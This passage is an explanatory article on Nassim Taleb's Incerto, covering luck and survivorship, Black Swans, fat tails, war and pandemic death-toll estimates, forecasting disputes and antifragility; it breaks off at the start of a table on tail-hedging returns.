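# Nassim Taleb's Incerto: Black Swans, Mediocristan and Extremistan

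## Luck, stories and games: from Fooled by Randomness to The Black Swan, 2001 to 2007

The Incerto is a series of five books about uncertainty by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American essayist and former options trader. (An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.) According to the *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, he traded derivatives for 21 years, then became a researcher and essayist between 2006 and 2010. The books are *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), *The Black Swan* (2007), *The Bed of Procrustes* (2010), *Antifragile* (2012) and *Skin in the Game* (2018). Taleb argues that people mistake luck for skill, that a few rare events dominate some parts of life, and that ordinary statistics is misleading there. His term for these rare events, "Black Swan", has spread well beyond finance, including into writing about the risks of AI.

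A few ideas from probability are enough to follow most of the argument. A probability distribution is a list of the possible outcomes with the chance of each. For a fair die, the outcomes are the six faces, and each has a one in six chance. The mean is the ordinary average, so the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. The numbers 49 and 51 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, while 40 and 60 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10.

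The bell curve, also called the Gaussian or normal distribution, is symmetrical, with values clustered around the mean and extremes quickly becoming very rare. If men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, about two thirds of men are between 168 and 182 cm tall, one in 740 is taller than 196 cm, and only one in 3.5 million is taller than 210 cm. Expected value is the average result of a gamble over many repetitions. It is calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5.

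### Luck and track records

*Fooled by Randomness* is largely about people who take credit for what chance gave them. In chapter 9, as The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 5* summarises it, Taleb exempts dentistry, sculpture and concert piano playing from this criticism, because a good record in those jobs does show ability. He does not exempt fund management.

Taleb imagines 10,000 fund managers, each with an even chance every year of making or losing $10,000. Anyone who has a losing year leaves the game. Bankers Anonymous' *Book Review* puts the number remaining at about 5,000 after one year, 2,500 after two, 1,250 after three, 625 after four and 313 after five (10,000 × (1/2)⁵ = 312.5). None of the survivors has any skill, yet each can show investors five straight winning years. The number of survivors would vary between runs of the simulation with a standard deviation of about 17, so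 295 or 330 would be unremarkable.

In *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb then makes the managers worse. He draws each year's result from an urn with 45 black balls for wins and 55 red ones for losses, so every manager is more likely to lose than to win. About 184 of 10,000 managers still go five years without a loss (10,000 × 0.45⁵).

The significance of a spotless record depends on how many people started. Among a million coin-tossers, about one should win 20 times in a row. In a talk published with his article *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (2004), Taleb calls the failures that nobody examines the "cemetery". He complains that *The Millionaire Next Door* draws on interviews with millionaires, who were found to be hard-working and willing to take risks, but not with bankrupts, who might have shown the same traits. The mathematics magazine *Plus* notes that advertising filters the evidence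 again, because the public mostly sees advertisements for funds that happen to be doing well.

The finance professor Philippe Jorion (2001) reviewed the book and found most of these ideas laudable but not new, since finance academics already allowed for chance in the records of asset managers. Taleb more or less agrees. In the 2004 talk he calls this the "soft problem" of randomness, which academics know how to correct for, though business and the news media have not caught up. The correction is to compare the number of long winning streaks with the number that luck alone would produce. If 600 of the 10,000 managers had won five years running, some of them would almost certainly have skill, though we could not tell which ones from the count. Real managers also hold many of the same shares and have their good years together, so a fair test has to allow for that.

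Counting wins can mislead even a trader who knows the odds. *Fooled by Randomness* includes Taleb's account of a meeting at which he put the chance of a rise in the stock market over the next week at about 70%. Someone pointed out that he had just boasted of a large bet on a fall. Taleb saw no contradiction. He asks the reader to suppose that the market has a 70% chance of rising, by 1% on average, and a 30% chance of falling, by 10% on average. The expected change is

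0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × (−10%) = 0.7% − 3% = −2.3%.

A trader who bets on the fall will lose in seven weeks out of ten but can still expect to make money overall. In a later lecture, *Why We Don't Know What We Talk About When We Talk About Probability* (2012), Taleb restates the example using the whole distribution, in which the middle outcome is a gain but the large falls pull the mean well below it. Currency traders who bought Mexican pesos for the high interest rate took the opposite side of this kind of bet. They collected steady income through long calm periods and lost their jobs when the peso collapsed, and new traders with no memory of the episode replaced them.

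The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the size of the rare fall, and the 10% is only a supposition. If falls averaged 2%, the expected change would be +0.1% and the bet would be a bad one. Taleb's next book deals with events whose size nobody has good grounds to estimate.

### What makes an event a Black Swan

Europeans believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia. Taleb took the black swan as his emblem and capitalised it for a particular type of event, which he defines in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. A Black Swan has three attributes:

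- It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
- It has an extreme impact.
- After it has happened, people construct explanations that make it look predictable.

Taleb's examples of Black Swans include the outbreak of war in 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc, the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. He also counts cases where something that everyone confidently expected doesn't happen.

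Whether an event is an outlier depends on what the observer knew beforehand. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb illustrates this with a turkey that is fed every day for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the evidence that people feed turkeys, but on day 1,001 the butcher comes instead. Someone who knew only the feeding record might apply Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating whether a run will continue, and put the chance of another meal at 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. This estimate rises with every meal, so it is highest on the day the feeding stops. The butcher knew the plan, so the event is a Black Swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

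Readers often look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for all observers. In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, Taleb calls this the most severe misreading of his idea. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. People can therefore remove some Black Swans by learning more, but they can also create them if science persuades them that a disaster cannot happen. Taleb's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on the methods of two Nobel-winning economists and collapsed in 1998.

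Philosophers call the turkey's difficulty the problem of induction, meaning that past cases, however many, do not guarantee the next one. Taleb credits David Hume and, long before him, the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, but he is interested in the losses that follow when people forget the problem. An observer of the turkey's first 1,000 days has no evidence that disaster is possible, and can easily mistake this for evidence that disaster is impossible. Taleb says that bankers made this mistake before 1982. In his telling, the accounts of large American banks looked conservative until that summer, when their Latin American borrowers all defaulted at once and the banks lost close to everything they had ever earned.

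Black Swans can be good as well as bad. Taleb looks for good ones in scientific research and venture capital, where a person typically has little to lose and much to gain from a rare success. Good Black Swans tend to arrive more slowly than bad ones. During the Lebanese war, his grandfather's enemies dynamited two family houses in a few hours, and rebuilding took two years. Taleb is therefore willing to call the computer a Black Swan even though its effects on society took decades to build up. How exposed a field is to Black Swans depends on whether it belongs to what he calls Mediocristan or to Extremistan, where one observation can dominate the total.

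### The narrative fallacy

The explanations that people construct afterwards involve what Taleb calls the narrative fallacy, which he defines in the book's *Glossary* as the need to fit a story or pattern to a series of facts, whether or not the facts are connected. Once an event has an explanation, it looks as if somebody should have foreseen it, and people then overestimate their ability to foresee the next one.

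Taleb applied the idea to the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks while it was still taking evidence in 2004. He expected the commission to exaggerate negligence, because its members already knew which of many possible disasters had occurred. He argued that a fair judgement would compare the negligence before the attacks with the normal rate of negligence towards all the threats officials then faced, including those that came to nothing.

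Taleb draws his evidence from psychology and neuroscience. *The Black Swan* describes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers prompted the right hemisphere to start an action, then asked the patient, whose speech came from the left hemisphere, to explain it. Patients readily gave a reason, although the left hemisphere had never received the prompt that caused the action. Taleb also cites a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that kills more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of a California earthquake that causes such a flood, and gave a higher figure. The second event must be less likely, because it is only one way the first could happen, but the added cause made it easier to believe.

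Taleb found much of the psychology he cites after he had reached his conclusions. In Walker's interview *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, he recalls that the first edition of *Fooled by Randomness* had no references. After meeting Kahneman in 2002, he read about 100 psychology books in six months and attached citations to sentences he had already written, which he admits was "not the most honest thing". Searching for support in this way is close to the error of confirmation he condemns in *The Black Swan*. The experiments are no less reliable as a result, but readers can learn little from the number of references in his books about how much contrary evidence exists. The flood study shows that people can prefer a story to the arithmetic, but it didn't test historians and doesn't show how often a particular history is wrong.

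Some causal histories are sound, and Taleb relies on a few himself. He writes that a law requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors would certainly have prevented the September 11 attacks, and that defaults in Latin America wiped out the banks' earnings. Both claims have support beyond a pleasing story, because the hijackers had to get into the cockpits and loan records show which borrowers defaulted.

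Taleb responds by recommending restraint. Under "epilogism" in the *Glossary*, he favours a way of reading history that gathers facts, generalises as little as possible and stays alert to the side effects of causal claims. He illustrates the difficulty with a melting ice cube. Anyone who sees the cube can predict the puddle fairly well, but someone who finds only the puddle cannot work out what shape the ice had. The comparison understates the evidence historians have, which usually includes letters, accounts and witnesses. The banking case still partly supports him, because the records show what destroyed the earnings but not that anyone could have known in 1981 when the defaults would come. His warning is strongest when applied to the step from explaining why something happened to claiming that people should have foreseen it.

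### The ludic fallacy

Taleb also criticizes people who use probability but take their idea of it from games. They treat real uncertainty as if it had known rules and odds, like dice, a mistake he calls the ludic fallacy, from the Latin for games. In *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, a draft of chapter 9 of *The Black Swan*, he tells two invented characters that a fair coin has landed heads 99 times in a row and asks them the odds of tails on the next throw. Dr. John, an engineer who works in insurance, says one half. Fat Tony, a street-smart dealmaker, says no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded.

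Ordinary probability theory also supports Tony's answer, as long as the calculation starts with some doubt about the coin. Suppose the chance that the coin had two heads was one in a million before the first toss. A fair coin produces 99 heads in a row about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so after the run a two-headed coin is the more likely explanation by a factor of about 6 × 10²³. Dr. John is right under the question's assumption that the coin is fair. But outside an exam nobody guarantees that assumption, and a person who never reconsiders it can lose a lot of money.

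Taleb makes the same point with a casino's real losses. He went to a conference at a Las Vegas casino intending to say that it was the wrong place to discuss uncertainty, because gambling has known odds. He then learned that the casino's largest losses and narrow escapes had nothing to do with gambling. A tiger maimed the star of its main show, at a cost of about $100 million. A contractor, angry about the settlement for an injury, tried to dynamite the building. For years an employee hid tax forms that the casino had to file on gamblers' winnings, and the casino nearly lost its licence and had to pay a huge fine. When the owner's daughter was held for ransom, the owner broke gambling law by taking the money from the casino. Taleb estimates that these events outweighed the risks in the casino's models by close to 1,000 to 1. The figure is rough, because it includes disasters that did not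 happen, such as the explosion, and their cost can only be guessed.

Taleb disagreed with Kahneman for the same reason. Participants in laboratory gambles usually read the possible winnings and the odds. Kahneman and Tversky used such choices to develop prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Taleb told Walker that he raised his objection when he first met Kahneman. In real life, he said, people underestimate rare events because they know neither the odds nor the payoff. He added that real disasters, unlike lottery prizes, have no standard size. He did accept the theory's account of how gains and losses feel, in which people would rather have their gains in instalments and their losses all at once.

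Both men could be right about rare events, since a person who reads "1% chance of losing everything" has been told the odds, while a trader who has never seen the loss has no figure for it. But Taleb's version is hard to test, because measuring how far people underestimate a rare event in ordinary life requires knowing its true odds, which he says are often unavailable.

Simplified models can also be useful, as Taleb's own work shows. His example of 10,000 fund managers is a coin-tossing game with known odds, and it gives investors a benchmark for luck. The casino fits his argument less well than he allows. He acknowledges that its gambling income was very stable, with bets spread over many tables and controls on the biggest gamblers. Losses from the risks it modelled may have been small partly because the casino had modelled and policed them. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 shows that management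 had neglected other dangers, but not that the money spent on surveillance was wasted.

In the prologue, Taleb writes that models "are not always wrong", only wrong in some applications. He argues that nobody knows beforehand which applications those are, and that the mistakes can be severe. He compares models to helpful medicines with random but very serious side effects. He makes exceptions, such as human height, where he told Walker he would rule out enormous deviations because biology limits how tall a person can grow. Where he knows of no such limit, he would rather make sure that an error is survivable than try to improve the forecast.

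## Mediocristan and Extremistan: the distinction and its tests, 2007 to 2020

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb asks the reader to gather 1,000 random people in a stadium and add the heaviest person on the planet. The teaching page *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan* quotes his answer that even the heaviest human biologically possible would make up only about 0.6% of the crowd's total weight. He then replaces that person with the richest, at that time Bill Gates, with a fortune of about $80 billion. Gates would hold about 99.9% of the wealth in the stadium, even if each of the others had $100,000.

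Weight therefore belongs to Mediocristan, while wealth, book sales and, in Taleb's view, almost all social quantities belong to Extremistan. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a technical companion to the Incerto, Taleb (2020) gives a version with two people. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

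A very large total in Mediocristan usually comes from several unusual values together. On a bell curve, two results in a row above 3 standard deviations are about 1,800 times as likely as one result above 6. In Extremistan, the single huge result is more likely. This difference matters to insurers, who can spread many moderate losses across their customers but may not survive one enormous claim.

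### Power laws and the missing typical event

Taleb usually describes Extremistan with a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that a value X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α, for x of at least x_min,

where x_min is the smallest possible value and α (alpha) is the tail exponent. If α is 2, doubling x divides the chance by four, and it does so at every size. Among people with more than $10 million, the share with more than $20 million is the same as the share of those above $20 million who have more than $40 million.

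The values above any threshold K follow the same law, with K in place of x_min. If α is greater than 1, the area under the curve (K/x)^α from K upwards is K/(α − 1). The average of these values is K plus that area, or αK/(α − 1). The table compares these averages with those for a bell curve, where the unit is one standard deviation.

| Threshold K | Average above K, bell curve | Average above K, α = 3 | Average above K, α = 2 |
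|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 15 | 20 |

On the bell curve, a value that passes a high threshold barely passes it, so the threshold itself is a rough estimate of the value. Human lifespans behave similarly. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) notes that a woman of 79 can expect to live about 10 more years and a woman of 90 only 4.7. Under a power law, the expected excess grows in proportion to the threshold, so there is no typical large event. Taleb guesses that wars killing more than 5 million people kill about 10 million on average, and that a war killing more than 500 million would kill about a billion.

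Taleb learned to think this way from Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for fractals, shapes that look alike at every scale. Taleb told Walker that Mandelbrot kept repeating there is no such thing as a standard deviation in Extremistan. The idea changed Taleb's work more than the crash of 1987 did, and he dedicated *The Black Swan* to Mandelbrot.

Mandelbrot's remark is literally true when α is 2 or less, because the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then infinite. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. Any finite list of numbers still has an average, but the average never settles as the list grows, because new record values keep appearing and are large enough to move it.

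Even a finite mean can be very hard to measure. Pareto's "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, corresponds to an α of about 1.13. Taleb calculates that estimating the mean of such a distribution as accurately as 30 observations do for a bell curve would take 10¹¹ observations. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put the number at 10¹⁴. Nobody has that much data by either estimate, and because about 92% of observations fall below the true mean, a small sample will usually understate it.

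Fat tails make most days in Extremistan quieter than a bell curve would suggest, and a few far worse. On a bell curve, 68% of observations lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Taleb notes that this share rises to between 75% and 95% as the tails fatten to resemble those of financial markets.

### Telling the domains apart

Taleb looks first at what produces a variable. Physical limits keep human height in Mediocristan. Prices have no such limit, he told Walker, because two people can agree on any figure. Multiplication is another sign of Extremistan, as in an epidemic, where each infection causes more infections.

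Taleb and colleagues show how multiplication can turn ordinary variation into a power law. Suppose an epidemic reaches a size of e^r, where r is its total growth and has a thin-tailed distribution with P(r > t) = e^(−λt). The chance that the epidemic exceeds x is the chance that r exceeds ln x. This equals x^(−λ), a power law with α = λ. In their example λ is ½, so r has a mean of 2 but the size of the epidemic has an infinite mean. If r followed a bell curve instead, the size would have a lognormal distribution, whose mean is finite.

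When nobody knows what produces a variable, Taleb treats it as belonging to Extremistan. One huge value can discredit a thin-tailed model, but a long period without extreme values doesn't rule out a fat-tailed one. This is a sensible rule for someone who must decide how much to risk. It is weaker as a claim about the world, because only knowledge of the mechanism, and not more data without extreme values, could show that he had put a variable in the wrong domain.

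### The four quadrants

The domain matters less when the size of an outcome has no effect on the payoff. A bet on who wins a football match pays the same whether the winning margin is one goal or six, but an investor's result depends on how far the price moves. In 2008 Taleb combined these two kinds of payoff with the two domains to map where statistics can be trusted.

| | Mediocristan | Extremistan |
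|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no payoff | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: statistics is usable, but few real decisions are this simple |
| Open-ended payoff | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: statistical claims are unsafe as a basis for decisions |

He advises people in the fourth quadrant to limit their possible losses where they can, which moves them into the third.

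One reason for his distrust is that the rarest events appear least often in the records. Estimating how often a 1-in-1,000-day event happens takes perhaps 3,000 days of records, and a 1-in-5,000-day event takes 15,000. In either case, an observer would expect to see only three such events and would have a 5% chance of seeing none. In Extremistan the rarest events also contribute most to the total, so the events that matter most are the hardest to estimate. Several distributions may fit the same records equally well and still give different probabilities for events larger than any recorded.

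Assuming a power law does not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to estimate α. Taleb made more than 40,000 estimates from samples of economic data and found a typical error of more than 1. The chance of exceeding 1,000 times the minimum is one in a billion if α is 3, but one in a million if α is 2.

Taleb is more optimistic in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, where he recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, since α can be estimated with less error than the mean can be measured directly. Even if he is right, the calculation magnifies any remaining error in α. For example, the mean is 4.3 times x_min if α is 1.3 and 11 times x_min if α is 1.1. When Walker asked about values of α that seem to recur in nature, Taleb replied that he "would not get married to these exponents".

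### Deaths in wars and pandemics

Taleb's best-known estimates come from work with the statistician Pasquale Cirillo. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They fitted a power-law tail to the larger conflicts and found an α between 0.63 and 0.67, which implies an infinite mean.

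Deaths from war cannot really have an infinite mean, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale before fitting the tail. If H is the world population and L the smallest conflict included, they replaced each death toll y with

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

This hardly changes recorded death tolls. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War, for example, become about 73.4 million. But as y approaches the whole population, z goes to infinity, so the usual methods for unlimited variables apply. They then converted the fitted tail back to real deaths and calculated its mean, which they call the shadow mean.

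For conflicts above 50,000 deaths, scaled to the population of 2015, the shadow mean was 36.8 million and the historical average 12.8 million. The claim that history understates war deaths about threefold comes from this ratio of 2.9. The ratio depends on the cut-off. It was 2.1 at 145,000 deaths, the threshold for the main estimates, and 1.85 at a million. Without the population scaling, it ranged from 1.6 to 7.5.

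Old casualty figures are often little better than guesses. For the Algerian war of independence, French sources gave 280,000 deaths and Algerian sources a million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore drew figures at random between the low and high estimates. In another test, they removed up to 10% of the larger conflicts, and the estimate of α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of those samples. Cirillo's section on war in *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting research, cites work by Aaron Clauset that also found extremely fat tails.

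The finding on trends was more contentious. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. He counts deaths relative to the population of the time, since that rate determines each person's risk. His case covers homicide, torture and cruel punishments as well as war. He did not rule out another great war, and he discusses the fat tail of war deaths at some length.

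Cirillo and Taleb reply that the decades since 1945 are too short to show a change in the risk of great wars. In their unscaled data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. They also found that large conflicts since 1500 fit a process in which wars occur at random at a constant rate. Under such a process, a 60-year gap has a 52% chance of occurring. If the death tolls are scaled to population, as Pinker prefers, the average wait falls to 35 years and the chance to 18%, which is still too high to establish a decline.

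They go further when they write that humanity has been "as violent as usual" over the last 500 years. A test may miss a trend in rare events because it has too little data, and elsewhere in the paper they say the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a structural change. Their result is a good reason not to treat the long peace as proof of safety from another world war, but it has little bearing on Pinker's evidence about murder or torture.

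Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated an α of about 0.6 and a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million.

The estimate for pandemics uses only about 25 epidemics that were large enough to include, and it is much less certain than the one for wars. Cirillo and Taleb estimate 1/α, which is above 1 when the mean is apparently infinite. For pandemics it was 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, compared with about four for wars.

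### What forecasts can do

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events with set deadlines. Organisers of such contests often use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Some volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, consistently did better than the rest, which is evidence of skill at this task.

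Taleb objects that yes-or-no questions ignore the size of an event. A war may kill two people or 600,000, and the answer to "Will there be a war?" is yes in both cases. Taleb (2019) calculates the resulting error in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. Suppose someone estimates the expected loss from disasters above a threshold K by multiplying their probability by K. For high thresholds, this is nearly right on a bell curve, but under a power law with tail exponent α the true figure is α/(α − 1) times as large, which is 1.5 times when α is 3 and 7.7 times when α is 1.15.

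Forecasters can reduce this error by answering a series of questions, such as whether deaths will exceed 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, but the series has to stop at some threshold K. Under a power law, values above K contribute a fraction (x_min/K)^(α − 1) of the mean. If α is 1.15 and K is 1,000 times the minimum, only about one event in 2,800 will exceed K, but those events account for 35% of the expected loss.

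Probability forecasts are still useful. Taleb accepts that elections, casino bets and one patient's survival over a fixed period are suited to yes-or-no answers. Taleb and colleagues also accept that the chance of passing a threshold can sometimes be forecast when the mean cannot. Calculating an expected loss requires both a probability and a size. Tetlock's methods can improve the probability estimate, but they don't help estimate the size of a disaster beyond the last threshold.

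Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis disagreed about Covid-19. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) reports that both thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis thought policy makers needed forecasts, and he wanted more reliable information before they made enormously expensive decisions. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2022) blame poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other things. Taleb thought it was a mistake to ask for a single predicted death toll, even if the prediction proved correct. Taleb and colleagues consider the mean unforecastable when the tail exponent α is 1 or less, and in practice when it is below about 2.5.

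Ioannidis also accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, because their 72 epidemics left out the tens of millions of small outbreaks that must have occurred. Taleb and colleagues reply that they studied only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for rare large values, focuses on the largest cases by design. This is a good defence of the estimate, which describes how bad an epidemic may become once it has killed 1,000 people. But officials facing a new virus also need to know how likely it is to kill that many, and the small outbreaks are relevant to that.

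The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts, calling them "close to useless", and added that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard. He noted that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April 2020 that the United States would have fewer than 40,000 deaths that season, which was far too low. Gelman still defended epidemic models that state their assumptions and give a range. Critics had mocked one modeller by treating the upper ends of his ranges as predictions, although most outcomes should fall below an upper bound.

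Forecasts can also work as warnings. If people respond to a prediction of many deaths by staying at home, a lower toll does not show that the forecast was wrong. But their response makes the forecast harder to test, unless the forecaster said beforehand what would happen under each response.

### The statisticians' objections

Statisticians reviewed *The Black Swan* in *The American Statistician* in 2007, and the probabilist David Aldous also reviewed it. They objected that fat-tailed statistics already existed, that the division into two domains is too sharp, and that researchers often fit power laws too readily.

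Taleb does not claim to have invented the statistics. He uses extreme value theory, and he credits actuaries of the early twentieth century with understanding that one loss can ruin an insurer. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, he complains that people tell him there is "nothing new about fat tails" just after producing an analysis that relies on variance. In 2008 he wrote that he had never disagreed with the statisticians who build the field, only with users of their methods. Readers of *The Black Swan* might have expected a broader criticism, since he titled one chapter "The Bell Curve, That Great Intellectual Fraud".

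Taleb largely concedes the second objection in his technical work, which treats the two domains as a convenient introduction to a scale. He ranks distributions from those with tails slightly fatter than a bell curve's up to power laws with no mean. The lognormal lies between these extremes. It resembles a bell curve when its variance is low and a power law when its variance is high, although its mean and variance are always finite.

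The physicist Álvaro Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, argued the third objection using the same 72 epidemics. He found that a lognormal fitted them about as well as a power law. He then ran Cirillo and Taleb's checks on artificial lognormal data and got results much like those from the real epidemics. A power law was adequate for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once smaller ones were included. The estimate of α also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as it would if the data were lognormal.

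Taleb had answered a similar question in *The Fourth Quadrant*, writing that his argument would not change if the distribution were not a power law, though it would take longer to phrase. Corral's figures partly support him. Corral's fitted lognormal, cut off at the world population, has a mean of about 11 million deaths, more than twice the historical average of 4.9 million. The historical average is too low under both the lognormal and the power law. The two curves differ most for the largest pandemics, which are more probable under the power law and on which there are hardly any data.

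## Acting without prediction: Antifragile and Skin in the Game, 2012 to 2020

There may never be enough data to say how likely the largest wars and pandemics are. In *Antifragile*, Taleb therefore asks how a person, a bank or a coffee cup would respond if conditions varied more than expected, rather than what will happen. This is often much easier to find out. An earthquake would clearly damage a porcelain cup more than a block of steel, even though nobody can predict the next earthquake.

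### Fragile, robust and antifragile

Variation harms fragile things, makes little difference to robust things and benefits antifragile things. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) connect these terms to the shape of a curve. A concave exposure loses more from an unfavourable change than it gains from an equal favourable one, so variation harms it, while a convex exposure gains more than it loses.

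In *Antifragile*, Taleb imagines a grandmother who is comfortable at a steady 70°F. She would not survive if she spent half her time at 0°F and half at 140°F, although the average would still be 70°F. If her health scores 100 at 70°F and 0 at either extreme, her average score across the two extremes is 0, not 100. Her health is a concave function of temperature, so one can tell very little about how she will fare from the average temperature.

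An option, such as the right to buy a share for $100, is convex. If the share ends at exactly $100, the right is worth nothing. If the share is equally likely to end at $80 or $120, the holder ignores the right in the first case and makes $20 in the second, for an average payoff of $10. With prices of $60 and $140, the average payoff rises to $20. The average share price is $100 in all three cases. The holder gains from variation without having to predict its direction, but still loses money on average if the option cost more than its average payoff.

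Taleb and Douady define antifragility as the mirror image of fragility, with the added requirement that the exposure be robust to losses. A gamble with enormous possible gains and enormous possible losses therefore counts as fragile.

They argue that anything breakable that is still intact must have a concave response to shocks. The Earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If harm were proportional to the size of a shock, the small ones would have destroyed every coffee cup long ago. One large shock must therefore harm a surviving cup much more than many small ones of the same total size. The argument is weaker for things that wear out. Some aircraft parts crack after many ordinary flights, so engineers have to count the small loads too.

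### The fragility test

Taleb and Douady turn the definition into a test. Take an outcome f that depends on some condition x, change x by the same amount d in each direction, and compare

f(x) with [f(x + d) + f(x − d)] / 2.

If f measures a benefit and the average is below f(x), the exposure is concave and variation hurts. If f measures a harm, variation hurts when the average is above f(x).

Their example is a government that expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If unemployment is equally likely to be a point higher or lower than forecast, the expected deficit is the average of these two, 312.5 billion. That is 112.5 billion more than the government thinks, even though its unemployment forecast is right on average.

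The test can also expose dangers that a single stress test misses. The bank Dexia got into financial distress a few days after passing one. If a bank has calculated its loss from a 15% fall in the stock market, Taleb and Douady would ask for the losses at 10% and 20% as well. Suppose the bank would lose $2 billion at 10%, $4 billion at 15% and $12 billion at 20%. The average of the first and last losses is $7 billion, well above the middle loss of $4 billion, so losses accelerate as the market falls further. The bank can see this without estimating the probability of a crash. Taleb and Douady compare the method to a faulty ruler, which can show that a child is growing even though it cannot give the child's height.

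However, somebody still has to calculate f, usually with the bank's own model. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that the test cannot detect an important variable missing from the model. It can also miss losses that begin outside the range tested. Taleb and Douady suggest trying falls of 25% and 30%, but a bank whose trouble starts at a 40% fall would pass those too.

### The barbell and the price of protection

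Taleb's best-known practical advice is the barbell, which combines very safe holdings with a small amount of very risky ones and avoids the middle. Someone with $100,000 might keep $80,000 in cash and spread $20,000 over speculative bets. If the cash is safe, this person can lose at most $20,000, however wrong the estimates behind the bets were. If the bets grow tenfold, the total becomes $280,000. Someone who puts the whole $100,000 into moderately risky assets has to rely on an estimate of how far those assets can fall.

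The limit on losses applies to only one round. If the bets fail completely every year and the investor restores the 80/20 split each time, $100,000 shrinks to about $33,000 in five years (100,000 × 0.8⁵). Small repeated losses were the main issue in Taleb's 2020 dispute with Cliff Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR.

Taleb and the investment firm AQR were arguing about tail hedging, which means paying for investments that rise sharply in a crash. The usual instrument is a put option, the right to sell at a price agreed now. Puts with an agreed price far below the market are cheap and usually expire worthless. Mark Spitznagel's hedge fund Universa, which Taleb advises, sells this kind of protection and reported a return of 3,612% for March 2020. AQR argued in *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) that such reports usually leave out the high long-term cost, and that investors should worry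 more about losses that unfold slowly. Financial Advisor's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges* reported that Taleb accused AQR on Twitter of issuing flawed reports, and that the exchange turned into personal insults.

Universa's huge percentage returns come mostly from the choice of denominator. Aaron Brown, in Bloomberg Opinion's *Those Astronomical Returns Aren't What They Seem*, compares them to the "return" of a householder who pays a $100 monthly premium and collects $250,000 after a fire. Brown puts the March gain at 12.8% of the whole portfolio a client was protecting, and the cost in an ordinary month at about 0.22%. He estimates that gains from the 2020 crash covered about five years of premiums, and gains from the 2008 crash about 20. A client who started in 2008 was well ahead, but the next 12 years might bring fewer crashes.

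Taleb replies that the cost of insurance must be judged together with what it lets a person own. He told Segal (2020), in *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World*, that people who find house insurance expensive should buy a smaller house. An investor with crash protection can hold more stocks and fewer bonds. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, cancelled its tail hedge in October 2019, partly because of the cost, and missed a gain of about $1 billion the following March.

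Michael Edesess tested a similar strategy on historical option prices in *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (Advisor Perspectives, 2020). Each January, his hypothetical investor put 3.33% of the portfolio into puts and the rest into stocks. The puts would pay only if the market fell by about 60%, although they would gain value earlier in a crash.

| Annual return | Stocks with puts | 60% stocks, 40% bonds | Stocks alone |
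|---|---|---|---|
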